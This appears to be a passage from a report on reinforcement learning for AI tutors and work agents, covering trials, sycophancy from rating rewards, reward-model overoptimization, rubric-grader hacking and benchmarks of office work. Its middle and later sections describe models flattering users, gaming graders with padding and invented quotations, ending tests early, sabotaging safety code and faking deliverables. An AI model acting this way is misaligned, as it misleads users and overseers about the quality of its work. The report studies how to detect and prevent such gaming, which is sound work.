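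A school could let the tutor try only methods that its teachers already consider acceptable. This restriction seems reasonable, but it gives up much of what Silver and Sutton hope for, because the tutor could never try a method that works but looks odd to teachers.

### Making the experiment smaller

Giving the system fewer options is the most effective way to reduce the number of real outcomes it must learn from. A tutor that writes its own messages has practically unlimited options, and most of them come up too rarely to measure their effect. A system that only chooses the next exercise may have four options, so every pupil's results help to compare them. Developers of educational software were using RL to make such choices before language models could tutor. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, for example, describes a system that tries to give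 each learner the fewest activities that maximise learning gains.

A developer can also reward an earlier result that predicts the final one, such as how many tries a pupil needs on Friday's exercises. This shortens the delay before the reward and makes it easier to tell which actions earned it. But the early measure may stop predicting the final result once the AI is trained to improve it, as happened when schools rewarded test scores.

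A platform with a million pupils could pool data across schools and run about 300 comparisons of 3,140 pupils each at the same time, if the schools gave comparable tests. If past scores explain half of the variation in exam results, adjusting for them cuts the number of pupils needed in each group from 1,570 to about 785. For the largest companies, finding enough pupils may be less of an obstacle than waiting for the exams and getting permission.

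### Choosing the next problem in Taipei

The five-month high-school trial that Adak and colleagues cite used all three of these ways to economize. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python course that 1,047 pupils from ten Taipei high schools took in the first half of 2025. The course had ten modules, each with recorded lectures and 40 practice problems at four levels of difficulty. Homework typically required 15 problems per module.

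All pupils had the same lectures and the same GPT-4o chatbot, which was set up not to give direct answers. Chung and colleagues randomly assigned each pupil to one of two groups. One group worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard in each module. For the other, an algorithm chose the difficulty of the next problem. At the end, pupils sat a paper exam in person, without devices, and outside graders marked it.

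| Pupils | Gain from adaptive order, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All 770 in the analysis | 0.156 | 0.031 |
| Beginners in Python | 0.215 | 0.012 |
| Pupils with some Python skill | 0.008 | 0.941 |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 | 0.045 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 | 0.752 |

Adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and schools, the overall gain was 0.150, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.28. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. If the true effect is 0.15, a trial this size would detect it only a little more than half the time, and trials with such low power tend to overestimate the effects they do detect. The difference between beginners and experienced pupils could also be chance, since, judging from the p-values, it is only about one and a half times its standard error.

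The analysis left out about a quarter of the participants, including pupils who dropped out and those the organisers suspected of cheating, though dropout didn't differ significantly between the groups. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with as much as six to nine months of schooling. That would be longer than the course, which suggests a conversion based on ordinary school years doesn't suit a first Python course.

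Still, this is much stronger evidence than usual. Chung and colleagues cite a review of 51 studies of ChatGPT in education in which the median group had about 36 students. A comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.66 standard deviations or more.

The exam tested the algorithm but played no part in its reward. Chung and colleagues instead rewarded it for choosing problems of the right difficulty, on a scale from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard):

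reward = 1 − 0.25 × |chosen difficulty − right difficulty|

They set the right difficulty by hand, using teaching expertise and data from a pilot. It depends on how far a pupil still is from mastering the module. This gap starts at 1 and shrinks after each problem:

new gap = old gap × e^(−τ(1.2 + difficulty))

Here τ (tau) is the pupil's learning speed. Easy problems are appropriate while the gap is above 0.6, medium ones down to 0.4, hard ones down to 0.2, and very hard ones from 0.2 down. A pupil with τ = 0.3 should get two easy problems, one medium, one hard, and then only very hard ones. A slower pupil with τ = 0.1 should get five easy problems before the first medium one.

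The algorithm has to estimate τ from the pupil's work. Most pupils fail on their first try because of typing mistakes, so recording only success or failure is of little use. A language model therefore reads the pupil's successive submissions and counts only those that change the program's logic. This count is a better early measure than the raw number of submissions, explaining 14% of the variation in learning outcomes compared with 8%. Records of earlier pupils provide a first guess at τ, and each solved problem refines it. To choose the next problem, the algorithm simulates 50 possible futures for each difficulty level, each ten problems long, and picks the level with the highest average reward.

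This is again a simulated student, but a very simple one that is repeatedly corrected using the real pupil's work. It can still mislead. When Chung and colleagues trained a neural network by ordinary RL on simulated pupils alone, it learned to always choose the hardest level. The formulas help to explain why, since the simulated pupil learns fastest from hard problems and never gives up. For a pupil with τ = 0.3, always choosing "very hard" earns 0.25 for the first problem, 0.75 for the second and 1 for each of the other 13, a total of 14 out of 15. In the pilot, harder problems seemed to help students who already knew some Python but not beginners, though that analysis covered only 28 students. The researchers added a penalty for starting too hard, and they used the planning algorithm, not this network, in the real course.

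The trial also had safeguards for pupils. They gave informed consent, a university ethics board approved the study, and the comparison group got a sequence that mirrors common practice. Both groups had to solve at least two problems at each of the three harder levels in every module, so the algorithm couldn't keep a struggling pupil on easy problems. In the pilot, the researchers swapped the groups halfway through for fairness, so that every student would experience more than one arrangement. As a result, they could compare the groups using only the data from before the swap.

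The trial supports a claim only about choosing the next problem, which is a small part of teaching. RL didn't change anything the chatbot wrote, and the lectures were recordings. The problems asked pupils to write programs, fix them or judge statements true or false, and a program could grade all three kinds. A course on essay writing would have no such grader. Chung and colleagues also randomly varied the chatbot's instructions on how to teach, and found no meaningful difference in exam scores. The versions shared most of their rules, so this suggests that small changes in a tutor's manner have effects too small for a trial of this size to detect, but it doesn't show that manner is unimportant.

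### Training on users' ratings

Pupils in the adaptive group solved about as many problems as the others but spent more time and made more attempts. A statistical analysis suggests that this extra engagement explains almost all of the gain, although Chung and colleagues caution that they didn't assign engagement at random. A developer might therefore want to reward engagement or satisfaction directly. Both are reactions from real users, and a popular product collects millions of them at almost no cost.

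On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o whose training included, among other changes, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting this behaviour, and that the ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

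An extra reward for predicted ratings can encourage flattery even when the main reward stays in place. Suppose a pupil asks about a weak essay. An honest reply scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.69 |

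Once ratings make up more than a fifth of the reward, training favours flattery, even if nobody decided that flattery is good. A developer who tests each new reward separately may miss their combined effect. OpenAI reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually. Because several changes were combined, the case doesn't show that the ratings alone caused the problem.

OpenAI's checks before the launch had much the same weakness as the reward. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation specifically measured sycophancy, and the company launched the model because of the positive user data. It has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when user trials look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first explanation, the company also blamed too much attention to short-term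 feedback. A tutor would face the same problem, since a pupil may enjoy hearing that an essay is excellent and learn only in the exam that it isn't.

Meta has also trained chatbots on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Training combines this model's score with a safety reward and a helpfulness reward based on expert annotators' comparisons. The other two rewards limit the influence of users' reactions, but the result still depends on how the three are weighted, as in the essay example.

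Later work at Meta gave such signals a smaller role. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried five signals from users and found them noisy even after extensive filtering. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences instead. They kept only two of the user signals, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued chatting within ten minutes, to select examples for the model to imitate. They consider using such signals in RL an open research question.

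In week-long trials, seven of the eight chatbot versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement, one by as much as 19.4% on a measure of its depth. Engagement is close to what the company wants from a chatbot meant to entertain, but it can mislead as a measure of tutoring. A pupil who finally understands why 3/4 + 1/8 is 7/8 may close the app, while one who is still confused sends another message within ten minutes. The extra engagement in Taipei came from better-chosen problems, but a system rewarded for engagement itself could increase it by leaving pupils confused.

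Silver and Sutton propose a more indirect use of users' feedback. In their example, a user asks for help with Spanish, a neural network turns that goal into a reward based on exam results, and the user's satisfaction gradually adjusts the network. They argue that developers could correct a bad reward step by step, much as people revise a target when they see others gaming it, though they don't guarantee perfect alignment. A commenter on *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to their essay, objects that such patches tend to work in every case developers test but fail in more extreme ones.

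A simpler difficulty is that learners may not know when the reward needs correcting. In the Turkish trial, for example, the pupils with GPT Base didn't realise that they had learned less. Asking pupils after the exam whether the tutor had helped would avoid some of this problem, but their answers would arrive as late as the scores.

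## How models game the measure, and how to catch it

A tutor model's score can keep rising in training after its teaching stops improving, whether the score comes from a judge model, a simulated student or real users. This kind of reward hacking is easy to miss because the grader often works well at first.

### Why training on a proxy helps at first and then does harm

In the earlier example of a judge that slightly overrates long comments on essays, the model's comments have real faults at first, and fixing them is the easiest way to raise its score. Once few real improvements remain, adding a paragraph may be the easiest way to gain another point.

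Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Paying people to grade enough answers would have cost too much, so a large learned scorer, the "gold" scorer, stood in for them. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" scorers learned its preferences from most of those labels. The researchers then trained a GPT-3 model against a proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For RL, this formula fitted the gold score well:

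gain in gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the distance that training has moved the model from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ). The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting point, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so by this formula a run that peaked at step 200 would lose its whole gain by about step 540.

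Random errors in the proxy don't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, though the gain is smaller. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, a 10-point rise in the proxy score means a 5-point rise in the gold score on average. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must have some other fault, such as the judge's preference for long comments.

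Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to higher peaks and less decline. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one in GRPO, had much the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same curve in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate scorer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √(min(log M, K)), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Leaving constants aside, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 22% (√(13.8/9.2) = 1.22). A developer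 who asks teachers for a hundred times as many preferences can therefore train only a little further.

### When the grader is fooled

A model trained on a rubric can learn to satisfy the grader instead of the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. One model graded the attempts during training. A panel of three others, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded them but had no influence on the training. Because the panel used the same answers and rubrics, any gap between the two scores must come from the graders.

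Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9%, 75.8% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
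| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1%, 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o mini looked usable as a grader before the model was trained, when only about 10% of its verdicts on the model's medical answers wrongly credited a criterion. Training made these mistakes more common because it rewarded them, and by the end most of the new credits were wrong. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and ended at 0.36, while GPT-4o mini's score ended near its peak. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, showed a similar rise in wrong credits.

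The share of wrong new credits would probably rise somewhat even without hacking, because chance errors make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. The score on HealthBench, the medical test with physician-written rubrics, is better evidence of harm. With GPT-4o mini as the training grader, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

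*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with an 8-billion-weight model. GPT-4o mini graded the model during training, and both it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to questions from outside the training set. In medicine, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the score Claude gave fell by about 22 points from its peak.

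Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, a criterion might require a comment to name a weakness and suggest a remedy, and the grader would accept the weakness alone. In another 35%, the grader credited something the answer only implied, or a claim without the reason the criterion required. In the remaining 29%, it accepted something on the right topic but different from what the criterion required. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

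So a stronger grader reduces the problem a lot but doesn't eliminate it. It is unclear how much remains, because the panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as each panel member did, scoring around 80 out of 100. Some of the credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been right. GPT-4o mini scored only slightly lower, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science, even though training with it as the grader went very differently.

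### When the rubric leaves something out

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse work if the rubric omits something that matters. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare answers from before and after the medical training that used GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions, but without it, the panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

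| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear style, while less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the share of safety disclaimers they included rose from 26% to 60%. Longer answers contained more claims and therefore more false ones, although the proportion of false claims was hardly related to how many presence criteria an answer met.

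It is easy to write a rubric like this by accident. For example, a teacher can list five things that a good comment on an essay should mention, but not every way a comment might be irrelevant, exhausting or subtly wrong.

The result depends partly on the panel's instructions for judging without a rubric, which were to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Also, no doctors compared the answers. On HealthBench questions, where answers grew less, the panel's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the score on the physicians' rubrics rose. The training therefore had mixed effects, but a developer who looked only at the rubric score would have missed a serious loss of quality.

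A stronger grader limited the damage. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31. But even the best of the four trained models beat its untrained version in only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

### What gaming looks like in ordinary work

In non-technical work, gaming rarely looks like cheating. A manager who saw only one of the examples below would, in most cases, think it was slightly poor work.

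| Form | In a tutor's work | In another job |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Six suggestions on an essay that needs one | A two-page answer to a customer's yes-or-no question |
| Naming a criterion without meeting it | "Let's look at your reasoning", followed by the standard method | A legal memo whose section on risks would suit any contract |
| Flattering the grader | "This feedback is specific, kind and easy to act on" | A report that certifies its own thoroughness |
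| Confident invention | A quotation that isn't in the pupil's essay | A clause that isn't in the contract |
| Drilling for the test | A session spent on the exact quiz question | A sales call that coaches the customer for the satisfaction survey |

*Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book's course on training from human feedback similarly describes gaming as giving verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. The tutors that leaked answers to simulated students gamed the measure more crudely.

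Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied some of these forms by giving a judge a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise, certain words or a blessing. Because they knew the bias and recorded the score without the bonus, they could tell when hacking began.

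Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. On instruction-following tasks, the model learned to use the favoured words by about step 116, but to praise itself only by about step 478. It learned features sooner when they already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced them along with the good work. A judge's bias towards encouraging phrases might therefore lead to hacking early in a tutor's training, because good comments often contain such phrases. In the other two runs the model never exploited the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

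The damage was sometimes large. Training on medical questions raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bias towards self-praise. The problem didn't always show up in general chat tests. After instruction-following training with the self-praise bias, the model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a chat test graded by a language model, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3.

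A model with tools can also cheat by looking up the answer. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that search online for the solution to a bug, or read later versions of the project in which the bug is already fixed. In an invented lawsuit, a model could similarly find the answer in notes the task writer left in the case folder.

### Five checks during training

A developer can look for all of this during training with five checks, starting with the cheapest:

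1. Read the highest-scoring attempts.
2. Score a sample with graders that take no part in the training, both with and without the rubric.
3. Ask experts to compare new attempts with old ones without telling them which is which.
4. Repeat these scores throughout the run and watch the gap between them and the training score.
5. If the outside scores fall while the training score rises, stop and repair the grader or the rubric.

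The developer should read the highest-scoring attempts because training makes attempts like them more common. If 5% of them share a trick, someone who reads 50 has a 92% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.95^50). Comparing them with attempts from earlier in the run makes new habits easier to notice. The developer should also check facts and quotations, because an invented quotation reads as well as a real one.

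The outside graders should come from different companies than the training grader, so that they are less likely to share its biases. They can be more expensive than the training grader because they only have to grade a sample. Yang and colleagues' outside grader cost at least 20 times as much per word as the training grader, so they used it only every 20 steps. But models from different companies can still share a bias toward long or confident answers, so the developer also needs experts.

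The following numbers are invented. A developer trains a model to comment on essays and checks it every 100 steps. At each check, teachers see 100 pairs of comments, each with one from the current model and one from the untrained model, and choose the better comment in each pair.

| Step | Training grader | Outside grader with the rubric | Outside grader without the rubric | Teachers who prefer the current model |
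|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 46 | 50 | – |
| 100 | 62 | 57 | 58 | 63% |
| 200 | 70 | 64 | 63 | 70% |
| 300 | 79 | 71 | 57 | 61% |
| 400 | 87 | 68 | 49 | 46% |

The outside grader with the rubric is stricter than the training grader from the start, which is harmless as long as both scores rise together. Between steps 200 and 300, both graders' scores for how well the comments fit the rubric rise, but the score without the rubric falls by 6 points, so the rubric probably leaves something out. Between steps 300 and 400, the outside score with the rubric also falls, while the training score rises by another 8 points. By then the model has started to exploit the training grader's mistakes too.

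The teachers alone wouldn't have given a clear warning at step 300. With 100 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so the drop from 70% to 61% could easily be chance, although the drop to 46% at step 400 almost certainly isn't. But together with the outside scores, the result at step 300 is reason enough to stop and read the comments.

Suppose the reading shows that most of the new comments make six or more suggestions. The developer returns to the step-200 model and adds a penalty to the rubric for more than three suggestions. Before resuming training, they should regrade the saved comments with the revised rubric. If it still ranks the step-400 comments above those from step 200, the penalty hasn't fixed the problem, and another training run would waste money.

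Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside grader. At each check, they let the model read the rubric and write answers to 300 questions. They then compare the probabilities that the same model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write answers that fit the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. In the runs with GPT-4o mini, the training grader's own score didn't show where that peak was. But this method can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it uses the rubric as the goal. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, it showed improvement almost to the end, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's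 answers when it judged without the rubric.

### What the remedies achieve

Using several judges can help, but it matters how the developer combines them. Liu and colleagues found that a plain average of the judges' scores didn't beat the better judge alone, but ignoring disputed attempts and giving confident judges more weight did. The size of the gain is uncertain because their best combination included GPT-4o mini, which also graded the test and which models easily learned to exploit in the other experiments. A developer who trains with several judges should also keep at least one out of training, so that an outside grader remains for the checks.

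To counter gaming, Yang and colleagues use a program that randomly drops some of a rubric's criteria at each step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. The program keeps the same criteria for all attempts at the same question, so that the comparison within the group is fair. The table shows the scores Claude gave the 8-billion-weight model.

| Criteria dropped at each step | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
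|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria reduced the late decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better model than training to the end with or without dropping criteria, although picking the best of 30 checkpoints slightly overstates the peaks. The method is therefore most useful when a developer can't check often enough to know when to stop. It can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

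Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, and report a further improvement.

Hard requirements stop a model from making up for a serious fault with small merits. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides criteria into essential and additional ones. An attempt that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, gets zero reward. The rubric for essay comments could make it essential not to rewrite the pupil's work. But if all eight attempts in a group break such a rule, they all get zero reward and the group produces no update to the model.

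Yu and colleagues also use a program to check any criterion that has a definite answer. A language model extracts the relevant value from the attempt without seeing the correct one, and the program compares the two. If the model saw the correct answer, it might copy that instead of reporting what the attempt contains. A judge assesses the remaining criteria.

When tested on 1,000 bad answers written to fool it, the grading model wrongly gave credit on 21.2% of the criteria without the program and 18.0% with it. Its accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% either way, so a test using only those answers would have missed the difference. The program helped modestly, but an 18% error rate still leaves plenty for a model to exploit.

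Training with the whole method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Training on final answers alone reached between 76.4 and 77.4. The benchmarks cover mathematics, charts, documents and questions about images. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the hard requirements. Still, any developer could use the two main ideas, which are to have a program check whatever it can and to hide the correct answer from the model that reads the attempt.

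When a rubric leaves something out, the most direct remedy is to revise it, but there is less evidence that this works. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes how to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. This takes fewer resources than repairing them halfway through a run, but nobody can predict every trick that a model will learn. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding penalties, changing the weights or updating rubrics during training, but leave these experiments to future work. For padding alone, the length penalty that Liu and colleagues tested is a simple fix with some supporting evidence.

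### Whether cheating spreads

Barber and Denain write that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year, but give no figures. Their interviewees still consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. One founder said that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations".

Reward hacking may also affect more than the model's work on the task at hand. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL in real coding environments they knew were vulnerable. One trick was to end the test program early so that every test appeared to have passed.

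As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but much of the misconduct remained in tasks where it used tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked much better. It still cheated on the tasks, but cheating no longer led to much misconduct elsewhere. The researchers attribute this to the model no longer associating cheating with misconduct in general.

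The experiment made hacking unusually likely, because the model had read about the tricks and practised in environments that allowed them. It also involved programming, where breaking a test is plainly cheating. If the explanation is right, a tutor that learns to invent quotations is more likely to develop other bad behaviour than one that learns to write overlong comments, because a model is more likely to associate invention with dishonesty. Nobody has shown that either habit would spread, but a developer who finds invented quotations in a tutor's best-scoring comments should also test the model's honesty on other tasks.

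## Testing whether the trained model can do the job

Training raises whatever score it rewards. If a fractions tutor's average reward rises from 0.4 to 0.8, that mostly shows the training ran as intended. The tutor may have become a better teacher, or it may have learned to game the judge model or the simulated student. Telling these apart takes evidence from outside the training.

### Five kinds of evidence

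| Evidence | Example for a fractions tutor | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The training grader's score | Simulated lessons earn higher rewards | The tutor has learned the grader's mistakes |
| An independent judge's score | A model from another company also rates the lessons higher | Both judges share a bias, such as a taste for long explanations |
| A blind comparison by experts | Teachers prefer the new lessons without knowing which are new | The lessons look good, but pupils learn little from them |
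| A result for a real pupil or client | Pupils do better on a test they take without the tutor | The tutor drilled them for that test, or they soon forget |
| A lasting result | Three months later, the pupils can use fractions in a recipe | Very little, if the comparison was fair |

The evidence gets stronger from top to bottom, but also slower and more expensive to collect. This order assumes that the studies are equally careful, because a blind comparison of 500 lessons can be more informative than a trial with 20 pupils who chose whether to use the tutor.

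A good result in one row doesn't guarantee a good result in the next. In the Turkish trial, for example, the plain chatbot raised practice scores but lowered scores on the unaided exam. The best evidence on office work is mostly in the third row. Experts compare documents, but nobody checks what happened to a client who received one.

### Three tests of office work

OpenAI's GDPval compares models' work with professionals' work in blind tests. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, covering 44 occupations. One task is to prepare a quote for a customer of a medical-equipment manufacturer. An expert from the relevant occupation sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one from a model and one from a professional, and decides which is better or calls a tie. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues report in *GDPval* that a comparison took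 over an hour on average. For the first results, each model attempted 220 tasks three times and three experts graded each attempt, so each score is based on 1,980 comparisons.

The best model at the 2025 release, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. Timothy Lee writes in Understanding AI that today's best models score more than 85%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. These percentages are the share of comparisons in which the expert rated the model's work at least as good as the professional's, not the share of a job that the model can do.

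Because ties count as successes, a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) lists a version of GPT-5.2 with 50% wins and 21% ties, for a total of 71%. If two equally good professionals tied as often, each would win half of the remaining 79% and score 39.5 + 21 = 60.5%. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore still behind the professionals, while GPT-5.2 was ahead of them. GPT-5.5 is further ahead unless ties have become much more common.

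AI performs much worse on the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, at an average price of about $600. They include animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

When the index came out in 2025, the best AI agent passed 2.5% of the projects (six). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5 (15 projects), 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 (20) and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (38). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. Fable 5's lead is too large to be luck, but the gap between the other two models could be luck.

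The third test, Mercor's APEX-Agents, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* says that professionals spent 5 to 10 days building each "world" and then wrote tasks that draw on its files. A judge model grades the work against a rubric written by experts. One of the test's measures, Pass@1, is the share of tasks on which a single attempt meets every criterion. In February 2026 the best score was about 30%. Mercor now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, plus or minus 4.3 points.

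| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well |
| Typical product | Office documents | Images, video, 3D models | A written answer |
| Grader | Experts, blind | Human evaluators | A judge model with a rubric |
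| A success | Better than the professional's work, or as good | At least as good as the freelancer's work | Every criterion met |
| Early best score | 47.6% | 2.5% | About 30% |
| Latest best score found | About 85% | 15.8% | 82.4% |

### When the test itself goes wrong

Mercor changed its test between the two scores in the last column, so the rise from 30% to 82.4% overstates the improvement. In July 2026, Mercor found that models were giving several answers to questions that had only one right answer. Its rubrics checked only whether the right answer appeared, so a model that valued a company using two methods had two chances to pass. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*.

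The behaviour closely resembles what rubric training produced in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, where most of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something. Bennett and colleagues don't say whether training caused it here. They audited the tasks so that each had a single findable answer, told the models not to hedge, and introduced a new judge model that gives hedged answers zero. Some older models lost more than 20% on Pass@1 because of this judge, even though they had been told not to hedge. However, the new judge also wrongly rejects 8.0% of good answers, up from 5.3%. Making the tasks clearer raised scores overall.

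The Center for AI Safety learned how far off an automatic judge can be when it tried to replace its human evaluators with one. It built an agent that opens and inspects the files as a client would, and set the agent's threshold so that it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as the human evaluators had. It then used the agent to judge two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automatic judge |
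|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but roughly tripled GPT-5.5's score. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to supply a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture made from it. Its 3D model was crude, so it made the picture with an image generator instead. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and look around, which today's agents do poorly. The score was this inflated even though, as far as the Center for AI Safety reports, nobody had trained GPT-5.5 against this judge. A developer who used such a judge's scores as the training reward would reward the model for convincing fakes.

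Human experts aren't a perfect standard either. Pairs of GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Averaging over many comparisons reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it doesn't remove preferences the experts may share, such as a liking for tidy slides. The comparison also wasn't fully blind, because the models' outputs had recognisable features. OpenAI's contained a lot of dashes, and Grok's sometimes included the name "Grok".

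### Why the scores differ so much

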